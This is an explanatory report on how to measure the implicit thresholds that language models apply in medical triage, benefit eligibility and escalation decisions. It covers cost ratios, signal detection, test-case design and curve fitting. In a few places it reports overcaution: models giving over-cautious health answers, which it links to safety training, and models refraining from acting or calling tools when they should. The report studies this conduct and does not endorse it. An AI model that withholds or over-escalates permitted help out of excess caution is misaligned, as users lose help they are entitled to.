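# Measuring the Implicit Thresholds Language Models Apply in Triage, Eligibility and Escalation Decisions

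## What a decision threshold is, and how much people's thresholds differ

A decision threshold is the strength of evidence at which a decision-maker switches from one course of action to another. Hospitals, lenders, benefits offices and content moderators all apply thresholds. Some are explicit, such as an income limit or a minimum credit score, but many exist only in the habits of the people who decide. Large language models now make or prepare similar decisions, such as whether a patient needs emergency care, whether an applicant qualifies, or whether an automated task should stop and wait for a person. A model that isn't told where to switch will still switch at some point, and that point is called its implicit threshold.

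Thresholds are easiest to see in triage, the sorting of cases by how soon they need attention. In an invented example, a 45-year-old man writes to a chatbot at nine in the evening. He came off a long flight three days ago, his left calf aches and looks slightly swollen, and he is breathing normally. One model sends him to the emergency department tonight, while another tells him to see a doctor within a day or two. Both replies mention a blood clot, and when he asks how likely an emergency is, both models put it at about one in ten. Physicians could defend either answer, which makes him a borderline case. The models estimate the same risk but differ on how much risk justifies going to the emergency department that night.

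Real test data contain many such splits. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 914 medical messages and case descriptions, asked twelve models to choose among four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For 170 cases, the reference answer used for scoring was a pair of neighbouring levels, both clinically defensible. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level in 74.5 percent of its answers that fell within the pair, and GPT-5-mini did so in 37.2 percent of its own. Those rates imply that GPT-5-mini gave a less urgent answer than Gemini on at least 49 of the 170 cases.

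A yes-or-no decision of this sort has two parts. In the study *How do physicians decide to treat*, a clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis first judges how probable the disease is, then decides whether the benefits of treating outweigh the harms. People can agree on much of the first part and still choose different actions. In the AcuityBench project, an emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most contested cases along with GPT-5.4's explanation of what made each one hard. One patient had pupils of unequal size after a blow to the head. The physician and the model both identified the deciding question as whether the inequality was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose home. Another patient had walked through a doorway near a bat. Both identified the deciding question as whether the bat could have touched her, but this time the model chose the emergency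 department and the physician chose home.

Linzmayer and colleagues interpret such splits as differences of threshold. That is plausible for either case alone, though two readers can agree on the deciding question and still disagree about its probable answer. But a model that is laxer than the physician about the head injury and stricter about the bat has no single threshold above or below the physician's.

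### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

The rule that ties a threshold to the consequences of error comes from medicine. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso. Their better-known 1980 paper added the option of ordering a test before deciding whether to treat.

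Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency. Sending the patient to emergency care is the right decision if there is an emergency. If there is none, it has a cost, C_false: the lost night, the bill, the bed that someone else needed. Keeping the patient away is right if there is no emergency and costs C_miss if there is one. The expected cost of sending is therefore (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of not sending is *p* × C_miss. Sending is the cheaper choice when

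*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 percent. The man with the sore calf, at 10 percent, is above that threshold, so he should go in tonight.

The formula can also be reversed to infer how a decision-maker weighs misses against false alarms. A decision-maker who switches at probability *t* acts as though a miss were (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 20 percent implies a ratio of 4 and a threshold of 1 percent implies a ratio of 99. The model that told the man to wait acted as though a miss were at most nine times as bad. This inference holds only if the probability behind the decision is accurate. If a model's estimate is one in ten but the true probability is one in fifty, the ratio implied by its decision differs from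 the one calculated from its estimate.

Pauker and Kassirer used utilities instead of costs. *The threshold model revisited* gives a version of their model that assigns a utility to each of four outcomes, which are treatment or no treatment, with or without the disease. C_false is then the utility a healthy patient loses by being treated, and C_miss is the utility a sick patient loses by not being treated. Both are net losses, so if an emergency visit finds nothing but spares a frightened patient a sleepless night, that benefit is subtracted from C_false.

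No single threshold suits all of medicine, because the harms of a wrong decision depend on the disease and the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which can kill quickly and which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on the lung, for which they want near certainty. The review *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold also shifts with the subjective weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits, and that there is no agreed method for determining it. Two careful doctors can therefore agree on how likely each patient is to have a disease and still treat different patients, without either making a mistake.

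Many decisions have more than two options, and each step between neighbouring options needs its own threshold. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the 1980 model as having two. The doctor does nothing below the test threshold, investigates between the two thresholds, and treats at once above the treatment threshold. A scale with four levels of urgency has three thresholds, and a language model can have a low threshold for calling something an emergency but a high one for telling anyone to see a doctor at all. A similar calculation applies to escalation, which means passing a decision to a person instead of acting on it, once the downsides of asking are included.

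### Two thresholds with the same accuracy

The cost rule determines where a threshold should be. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, describes how moving the threshold changes the errors. The theory assumes that each case produces a numerical score for how strong the evidence looks, and that the observer answers yes whenever the score exceeds the threshold. Scores for emergencies are higher on average than scores for non-emergencies, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold produces some errors.

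Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for non-emergencies and 2 for emergencies. An observer with a threshold of 0.5 catches 93.3 percent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 30.9 percent of non-emergencies. A second observer, with a threshold of 1.5, catches 69.1 percent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 6.7 percent of non-emergencies. If the two groups are the same size, both observers are 81.2 percent accurate, because each classifies one group correctly 93.3 percent of the time and the other 69.1 percent.

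| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| False alarms among non-emergencies | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Emergencies missed, per 1,000 patients with 100 emergencies | 7 | 31 |
| False alarms, same 1,000 patients | 278 | 60 |
| Accuracy, same 1,000 patients | 71.6% | 90.9% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 19 and a false alarm 1 | about 400 | about 650 |

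The lower half of the table shows that accuracy can rank models in the wrong order, which is worse than hiding the difference between them. Emergencies are usually the minority. When they make up a tenth of the patients, the threshold of 1.5 is clearly more accurate because it classifies so many of the easy negatives correctly, but at a cost ratio of 19 it is the more harmful of the two.

Two formulas recover the hidden quantities from the observed rates. Write H for the share of emergencies caught, FA for the false-alarm rate, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

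*d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(FA) and *c* = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(FA)].

*d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two groups. It measures ranking ability, which is how well the observer orders cases from less to more serious, wherever the threshold lies. It equals 2 for both observers in the example. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is −0.5 for the lenient observer and +0.5 for the strict one. Writers on signal detection call *d′* "sensitivity", which is easy to confuse with emergency sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that are classed as emergencies. In this idealised picture, moving the threshold changes emergency sensitivity but not *d′*.

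Language models show the same pattern. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of when a model should call an outside software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and accuracy on cases that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. A developer who saw only these scores could not tell that Gemma needed to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

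### Where an implicit threshold comes from

Nobody gives a language model an explicit threshold such as 5 percent, so the threshold has to come from somewhere else. One possibility is that the model fills a gap in its instructions. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* used a triage prompt from earlier studies that is fairly typical of such prompts. The prompt defines an emergency by the action to take, "Call 911 or go directly to the emergency room", and a non-emergency as a matter for a doctor in, for example, the next week. It gives no probability and doesn't compare the harms of the possible errors, so the model has to supply the threshold when it decides how to handle a 10 percent risk.

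More specific instructions do change the outcome. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department, once with only a prompt and once with added access to relevant sections of the city's triage guideline and similar past cases from the same hospital. With the added material, over-triage, the assignment of more urgency than the reference answer, fell from 28.8 to 12.7 percent. A higher threshold alone should have increased under-triage, but under-triage barely changed, from four patients to three, and accuracy rose from 54.2 to 80.2 percent. The added material evidently also improved the model's judgement of the cases, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the original over-triage came from a threshold the prompt left unspecified.

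The tone of a prompt can also affect a model's risk tolerance. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.64, which is average for a person. A cautious prompt lowered its score to 14.69, and an aggressive one raised it to 42.15. The test was about money rather than triage, but the results suggest that a phrase such as "err on the side of safety" in a hospital's prompt could unintentionally shift a model's threshold.

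The other possible explanation is training, although the evidence that it can shift thresholds is stronger than the evidence that it has. Dong and colleagues asked models questions such as whether using a humidifier is a wise choice when a room is very dry, and scored by rule how much each action would help. An action that leaves things no better scores zero, and a model's crossing point is the score at which it answers yes half the time. They then made temporary copies of four models, added a fixed pattern to the copies' internal activity so that they said yes more readily, and trained the originals to imitate them. The crossing point of Qwen3-8B moved from +2.33 to −2.11, whereas imitating a copy with a random pattern barely moved it. The ability to rank actions by how much they help showed no significant change in any of the four models, although for two of them the data were too noisy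 to rule out a modest change.

It is less clear whether commercial training does this by accident. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Something about how the later release was made presumably explains the gap, but the comparison does not show what it was.

Beyond that point, the explanations are conjecture. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, propose that models absorb risk preferences from the human decisions described in their training text and from the human feedback used to refine them. This is reasonable, but their experiments measured finished models and did not test it. *Position* (2025), an essay with a small qualitative dataset, attributes over-cautious health answers to safety training and calls the result over-alignment. Wang and colleagues come closest to a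 before-and-after comparison. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about two and four points lower in risk tolerance, respectively, than the versions without that tuning. This fits the safety-training explanation, but the differences are small, all four scores fall in the "average" band, and instruction tuning includes much besides safety.

The safety-training explanation also has a problem, because caution can mean either a low threshold or a high one. In medicine the cautious choice is usually to send the patient in, which means a low threshold, while for an automated system about to act it is usually to refrain, which means a high one. Dong and colleagues found a tendency to refrain in 18 of the 21 models whose crossing points they could determine well, though in several of these much of it was simply a preference for the word "No". Penalizing a model for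 both harmful actions and missed dangers could raise its threshold for some decisions and lower it for others.

It is also unclear whether a model has one general attitude to risk. Sun and colleagues had six models rate the danger in a situation and then choose an action, in drone navigation, clinical triage and investment. Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three settings. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models and found almost no relation between a model's crossing point on the household questions and its criterion on three of four outside benchmarks. Agreement among five models is weak evidence for a general trait, and the larger comparison counts against assuming one, so a threshold measured in one kind of decision is poor evidence of the threshold in another.

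### How far people differ

Human decisions do not provide a clear standard. Sun and colleagues also gave their three tasks to 100 people, whose attitudes to risk ranged more widely than the models' did. Outside the laboratory, the largest body of data is on emergency nurses.

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the level nurses assigned with the care patients went on to need in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals. About a third of the assignments were wrong. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* reports that 28.9 percent of visits were over-triaged and 3.3 percent under-triaged. The nurses recognised only 66 percent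 of critically ill patients, even though those rates suggest a low threshold. Critically ill patients are rare, so missing a third of them adds little to the under-triage rate across all visits. A comparison between a model and "the human error rate" therefore depends on which denominator the rate uses.

Misses are even more frequent in some dangerous conditions. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 adults who turned out to have a major heart attack, a tear in the aorta or bleeding around the brain. Nurses under-triaged 36.7 percent of them. They gave a middling level of urgency to 39.2 percent of the brain bleeds and 16.1 percent of the heart attacks. The two groups also differed in the symptoms they reported, as 78.7 percent of the heart attack patients reported chest pain, while only 45.8 percent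 of those with a brain bleed reported a headache. A difference in threshold probably doesn't explain the gap in urgency, since the same departments saw both groups.

Nurses at an Istanbul hospital erred in the other direction. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) compared nurses' triage of 1,505 children with a paediatric specialist's rating, which they took as the reference answer. The nurses agreed with the specialist on 53.1 percent of the children, under-triaged 34.5 percent and over-triaged 12.4 percent. They recognised 37.2 percent of the critical cases. This is nearly the reverse of the Californian pattern, although some of the difference must come from the patients, who were children, and from the reference answer, which in California was later use of care. Neither study estimated any individual nurse's threshold,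 and the error rates they report depend on both the threshold and the quality of judgement.

The cost ratio depends partly on the consequences of these errors. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, found that under-triaged patients with serious conditions waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones. Over-triaged patients with minor conditions waited 3 minutes longer and spent 42 minutes more in the department than correctly triaged ones. On average, a nurse's miss had fairly minor consequences. One likely reason is that patients were already in the building, where staff could notice if they got worse. A chatbot can't monitor someone it tells to stay at home, so its C_miss is larger and its threshold for emergency care should be lower than a triage nurse's, even for identical symptoms.

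Thresholds are easier to see among officials who decide legal claims, because many of them draw from the same pool of cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. Differences between the applicants probably don't explain a gap that large.

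Decisions on disability claims vary less but affect far more people. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used the fact that some American disability examiners allow many more claims than others. They estimated that 23 percent of applicants were on the margin, meaning that a stricter examiner would have refused them and a more generous one would have approved them. An applicant on the margin has some chance of being assigned a generous examiner, but an agency that gave all the files to one model would decide every such claim by the same implicit threshold.

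## Writing test cases and estimating a threshold from the answers

To find that threshold, an evaluator writes cases of known strength, gives each one to the model many times, and looks for the strength at which the model switches from refusing to approving. In an invented example, a law grants a benefit to people who need "substantial" care from another person but never defines "substantial". An agency is choosing between two models, A and B, to read the applications and answer yes or no.

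### Choosing what to vary

The simplest design is a ladder, a single application in which one fact rises in steps. The evaluator describes a woman of 58 with rheumatoid arthritis whose daughter helps her wash, dress and cook, then makes seven copies that differ only in the weekly hours of care, from 10 to 40 in steps of 5. Apart from chance, any change in the decision must come from the hours, and the threshold is in a unit the agency already uses. But the result applies only to this woman, and a model might have a different threshold for a man with dementia. Changing the hours can also change what the model infers about other facts. It may take 40 hours of care as a sign that the arthritis is severe, so the application should state the severity explicitly, in the same words in every copy.

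Real applicants differ in many facts at once, and the facts tend to go together. People who need more care, for example, are often older. Survey researchers therefore use a factorial design, which combines every value of one fact with every value of the others. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig explain in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* that this separates influences that are often mixed in reality. *Determinants of intentions to monitor antihypertensive medication adherence in Irish community pharmacy* notes that when studies of health professionals use ordinary written cases, researchers can only speculate about which detail explains a response.

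Facts and their values need to be chosen carefully. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, asked Austrians what income would be fair for invented employees. They took their facts from a standard economic equation for wages and from earlier surveys, and they based the values for education, experience and parental leave on the distribution among real Austrian employees. Five facts with two or three values each gave 162 employees. They report that they gave each occupation its own surname and noticed only after the fieldwork that they couldn't separate the effect of the name from that of the occupation. Researchers also have to remove combinations that make no sense. *Decision making preferences in the medical encounter* started from 432 possible cases and excluded, among others, preventive treatments whose omission does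 immediate harm.

Human respondents get tired, so Steiner and colleagues showed each person only nine employees. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* warns that how researchers choose such subsets strongly affects how they can analyse and interpret the results. A model can answer the full set. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four factorial surveys to eleven models, 200 times per case and with the answer scale in both directions. Their largest survey, about fair wages, produced 518,400 answers per model. The roughly 500 people who took the same survey rated eight cases each.

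Factorial surveys vary many details at once, which makes it harder for people to guess what the researcher is after, so they give fewer socially desirable answers. Instruction-tuned models gave such answers anyway. For example, German respondents kept more distance from people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians significantly above Poles or Ukrainians. In less explicit tests, Weeber and colleagues still found biases against disadvantaged groups. An evaluator who states an applicant's nationality in the benefit file may therefore measure the model's response to the explicit mention, which can differ from its treatment of a real file where only the name indicates nationality.

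When several facts vary, yes-or-no answers can also make them appear to interact when they don't. Suppose that, for model A, living alone counts for as much as four extra hours of care, whatever the applicant's hours. At 20 hours it might raise the approval rate from 40 to 77 percent, while at 40 hours it changes almost nothing because A already approves nearly everyone. An analyst who compares percentages will wrongly conclude that living alone matters only for people with moderate needs. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reproduced this effect in synthetic data with no real interactions between facts. Rounding the underlying scores to answer categories produced, on average, more than three apparent interactions per dataset that were large enough for the paper's test to detect. A logistic fit avoids the mistake in the example because it models the underlying strength of the case.

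Many decisions don't depend on a number that can be raised from one test case to the next. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests when models refer users to professional help, using 840 matched messages that cover 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, with five paraphrases at each level. The insomnia messages run from "I've been sleeping well" to lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night. Such cases read more like what people write, and the paraphrases show how much a model's answer depends on wording. Matched psychiatric cases can also test whether a model ranks severity correctly. But the levels only give an order. Nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, or whether level 2 insomnia is as serious as level 2 suicidal thinking, so a crossing point of 1.6 can only be read as somewhere between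 mild and moderate.

For escalation, the test cases can vary a stated accuracy figure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), for example, told models how often a simple prediction rule was right for cases like the one at hand. Because this figure is a probability, the resulting threshold converts directly into a cost ratio. The method works only if the model relies on the stated figure. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability that an answer was correct, but Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimates. For those two models, a threshold on the stated scale partly reflects their own estimates.

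### Fixing the reference answers

An evaluator can find the crossing point without reference answers, as long as the cases lie on a scale from weak to strong. The evaluator needs reference answers only to judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

A written rule is the most exact source of evidence scores. In the household questions that Dong and colleagues used, a situation has a position *v* on a physical scale with the goal at 0, and a tool moves it by an amount *m*. The evidence score is |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|, which is how much closer the tool brings the situation to the goal. A very dry room is at −2, so a humidifier that adds 2 scores 2 − 0 = +2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 scores 2 − 5 = −3. The rule accepts only scores above zero, so it rejects a tool that overshoots and leaves the room equally far from the goal on the other side, which scores 0. Models accepted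 such tools about as often as helpful ones, and Dong and colleagues could not tell whether the models' boundary or the rule's was in the wrong place.

A rule also fails if the question doesn't convey it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models that return a probability instead of text. The reference answer to its triage question was yes only for patients at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index. All the models above a certain size answered yes for every level 1 patient, but also for between 72 and 100 percent of patients at levels 2 and 3, who are urgent but stable. When the question was changed to exclude those levels explicitly, the yes-rate for these patients fell to zero and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points. The models could already tell the levels apart, but the original question hadn't made clear where to draw the line between yes and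 no.

Outcomes are another source, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient turned out to need surgery. But they are missing for the cases that matter most, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. For the care benefit, no outcome would show whether someone's needs were "substantial". Evaluators often fall back on past decisions, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did with loan approvals. Past decisions reflect the thresholds of the people who made them, so a model that agrees with them has matched those thresholds, whether or not they were good.

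The remaining option is a panel of experts, who can express doubt if they are allowed to endorse two neighbouring answers, as the physicians who rated cases for Linzmayer and colleagues were. For borderline cases, the evaluator should keep the full distribution of votes. Suppose that 12 of 20 benefit assessors would approve the woman with arthritis at 25 hours and 8 would refuse. If the evaluator keeps only the majority answer, a model that refuses her is marked wrong on every run, even though 8 assessors would also refuse. Over many such cases, a difference in threshold will look like poor judgement.

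The evaluator can also use the full set of votes to plot the share of assessors who approve against the hours of care. This share rises with the hours, and the point where it passes 50 percent can be compared with the model's. Five assessors are too few to estimate the share reliably on a single case, since the standard error is about 22 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. The steepness of the two curves isn't comparable, because differences between assessors' thresholds flatten the panel's curve, while the model's curve comes from repeated answers by one decision-maker.

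Using a language model to write the cases risks circularity. If model A is asked for an applicant with "borderline" care needs, it will tend to describe someone near its own threshold. On such cases, A will look well balanced and a stricter model B will look harsh, although the cases show only that the two models differ. If A also supplies the reference answers, it is almost certain to score well. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used a mix of model assistance and manual curation to produce 3,000 decision cases. It compared the features in these cases with those in ten open-source decision systems and found an overlap of at least 80 percent in every field. That check would catch cases built on the wrong facts, but not cases with the wrong severity.

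Benson and colleagues avoided the problem by writing their messages by hand and having a different team member, with training in psychology, check the severity of each. Dong and colleagues let models judge only what each tool does and how strongly, and computed every answer from the rule. A model from an unrelated family then repeated 150 of the judgements. It put 67.3 percent of the tools in the same band of strength and the rest one band away. Simulated errors at that rate made the tested models look readier to act than they were, so such errors can't explain the reluctance that the study found.

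### Getting graded answers

A single yes at 25 hours reveals little about where a model switches between no and yes. The evaluator needs a response curve, which plots the share of runs in which the model answers yes against the strength of the case.

The most direct method is to ask the same question repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. The answers can vary because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. An approval rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points with 100 runs and 25 points with four. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used only four runs per question but spread them over 20 questions, which allowed it to cover 106 models. In that study, reasoning models used up a small word allowance before they answered, and three models went out of service before the work ended.

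Repeating a question adds little when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Dong and colleagues ran nine models a second time with a different random seed and got the same answer on 93 to 100 percent of questions. Their main data come from 1,880 different questions, each asked once. For the care benefit, the evaluator would do better to write 20 applicants and run each step 20 times than run one applicant 400 times.

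Some systems let the evaluator read the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, so that one query replaces a hundred. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. They may be of little use with a model that reasons first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. They also need to be checked against the model's written answers. Dong and colleagues used the probabilities only where they reproduced at least 99 percent of a model's answers. On one benchmark, the researchers had to leave out 959 of 1,878 questions for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B because no answer word appeared in the positions they had recorded. Evaluators can also check whether a model's internal decision signal rises steadily with the strength of the evidence, as in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026).

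A probability cutoff of 0.5 can also make a model label too many or too few cases positive. *TrialJev* (2026) used answer probabilities to judge whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. At a cutoff of 0.5, one model with 9 billion parameters called 61.8 percent of cases eligible and another, built on Qwen3.8-27B, called 45.7 percent eligible. According to the reference answers, 56.5 percent were eligible. The paper recommends setting the cutoff on separate data, with a target for how many eligible patients the system should find.

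An evaluator can also ask the model how likely it is that the applicant qualifies. This works with any model, but it measures the model's belief rather than its decision. Two models can give the same probability and act differently, as with the man with the sore calf. The decision may not even depend on the belief. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), human experts and models both rated people's level of functioning and decided whether to grant disability benefits. The ratings had no statistically significant relationship to the decisions in either group.

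Beliefs are more useful as the horizontal axis of a response curve, with separate decisions on the vertical axis. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated thresholds on such a scale and compared them with the thresholds specified in the prompts. The strongest model's thresholds were close to the specified ones. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing and were often higher when the prompt described the action as placing a bet.

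Pairwise comparison replaces "does she qualify?" with "which of these two needs more care?" From many such choices, the Bradley-Terry model gives each case a score *s*, so that the probability of choosing case *i* over case *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no comparison. Comparisons can therefore put the cases in order but can't show the score at which the model starts answering yes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) shows a related problem in models that predict hazards. With a threshold of 0.23, which suited the original model, that model wrongly rejected 1.7 percent of conditions. After training on pairwise comparisons, it wrongly rejected about 13 percent at the same threshold, and raising the threshold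 to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the resulting loss. Comparisons work best alongside direct decisions, much as Steiner and colleagues had people both rank the invented employees and assign them incomes.

An adaptive staircase saves queries by choosing each case based on the previous answers. The next applicant needs fewer hours of care after a yes and more after a no, so the sequence closes in on the threshold. Psychologists use the method because their subjects' time is limited. In *Transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation modulates auditory-evoked responses and conflict adaptation* (2026), people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted. One staircase started from a large tilt and another from a small one, each ran twice, and the researchers fitted a single curve to all 160 answers. QUEST+, a more elaborate method described in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context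 Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), always picks the case with the highest expected information gain.

These methods concentrate their questions near the threshold and ask few at the extremes. *ALINE* (2025) found QUEST+ comparatively poor at estimating how often an observer errs on obvious cases. This is a weakness with language models, since some refuse even the strongest cases. The statistics are also harder because each question depends on the estimate so far, a problem that *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (2025) addresses. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied adaptive testing to models with medical questions and could stop once the standard error was small enough, but it measured ability, not a threshold. Queries to a model are usually cheap and can run in parallel, while a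 staircase must run them one at a time. A fixed ladder is therefore the better default unless a single run is expensive.

### Fitting the response curve

Suppose the evaluator runs each step of the care ladder 100 times with each model. The usual curve for the approval rates is the logistic,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*x* − *τ*)/*s*).

Here *x* is the weekly hours of care, *τ* is the crossing point, and *s* is the logistic scale, which is smaller for a steeper curve. Statistical software usually reports an intercept *b*₀ and a slope *b*₁, so *τ* = −*b*₀/*b*₁ and *s* = 1/*b*₁. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) uses the same formula to find how much evidence people need before they choose to intervene.

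In the invented example, A crosses at 21 hours and B at 29, and both have a scale of 2.5 hours. The fitted approval rates are as follows.

| Weekly hours of care | Model A approves | Model B approves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 15 | 8% | 0% |
| 20 | 40% | 3% |
| 25 | 83% | 17% |
| 30 | 97% | 60% |
| 35 | 100% | 92% |
| 40 | 100% | 99% |

At 25 hours, A is 4 hours above its crossing point, and 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, so it approves 1 / (1 + e^−1.6) = 83 percent of the time. B is 4 hours below its own crossing point and approves 17 percent of the time. With a scale of 2.5, each model goes from 25 to 75 percent approval over about 5.5 hours. Neither threshold can be converted into a cost ratio, because the conversion requires the probability that someone with 21 hours of care is entitled to the benefit, and the law gives no basis for one.

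With 100 runs per step, the standard error of each crossing point is about 0.35 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval is 20.3 to 21.7 hours for A and 28.3 to 29.7 hours for B. These intervals are narrow because they cover only repeated answers about one woman with arthritis. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its own intervals have the same limit, mainly reflecting variation between repeated runs and not uncertainty about new scenarios. If the evaluator writes cases for 20 applicants and A's crossing point varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 hours, the 95 percent interval for the average extends about 1.4 hours either side, however many runs each applicant gets.

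The interval calculation has to account for this. A bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data, should draw whole applicants with all their steps and runs. Dong and colleagues resampled whole situations, and Weeber and colleagues grouped their errors by case. When both models have read the same applicants, the evaluator can gain precision by subtracting A's crossing point from B's for each applicant and averaging the differences, since an unusual applicant may well shift both crossing points.

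Some models also err at random on obvious cases. A more general curve, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) sets out, allows for this:

P(yes) = *γ* + (1 − *γ* − *λ*) *F*(*x*).

*F* is the logistic curve, *γ* is the yes-rate for hopeless cases, and *λ* is the refusal rate for the strongest ones. If a model with a scale of 2.5 hours refuses 20 percent of the strongest applications, its approval rate levels off at 80 percent and passes 50 percent about 1.3 hours above the midpoint of *F*. Evaluators should state which of these two points they report as the threshold.

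### How many applicants the difference affects

The eight-hour gap between A and B matters only if real applicants fall within it. The simplest way to estimate its effect is to count those applicants. If 1,800 of the agency's last 10,000 applicants needed between 21 and 29 hours of care, the choice of model matters for roughly 18 percent of applicants. A better estimate is the average difference between the two fitted approval rates, calculated at the hours in each real file. If applicants are spread evenly across this range and some way beyond it, the two estimates agree, because the area between two logistic curves of equal scale equals the distance between their crossing points.

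They can diverge when many applicants report the same number of hours. Families may well count care by the day, so applications would cluster at 21 hours a week (three a day) and 28 (four a day). At 28 hours, A approves 94 percent and B approves 40 percent, so about half of these applicants would lose the benefit if B were used instead of A. The simple count includes everyone at 28 hours.

The average difference gives the net change in approvals, which is smaller than the number of files on which the models disagree. At 25 hours, single runs of A and B disagree 72 percent of the time, and two runs of A disagree 28 percent of the time. Both estimates also assume that the models treat hours in a real file as they do on the ladder. With a factorial test, the evaluator can also enter each file's other facts into the fitted formula. The most direct check is to run both models on a random sample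 of real files.

### Thresholds outside the range of the test

A straight line is easier to fit than a logistic curve, but it distorts the result. Straight lines fitted to the approval rates in the table put the crossing points at 22 and 28 hours, six hours apart instead of eight. The flat stretches at the top and bottom of each curve pull the line's crossing point towards the middle of the ladder.

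A fitted line can also produce an impossible threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted lines to the rate at which models passed decisions to a person, plotted against the stated accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the line reached 50 percent only at an accuracy above 100 percent. Suppose a model passes on 95 percent of decisions at a stated accuracy of 60 percent, and 75 percent at a stated accuracy of 95 percent. The line falls 20 points while accuracy rises 35, so accuracy must rise almost 44 more points for the line to reach 50 percent, giving a threshold of 139 percent.

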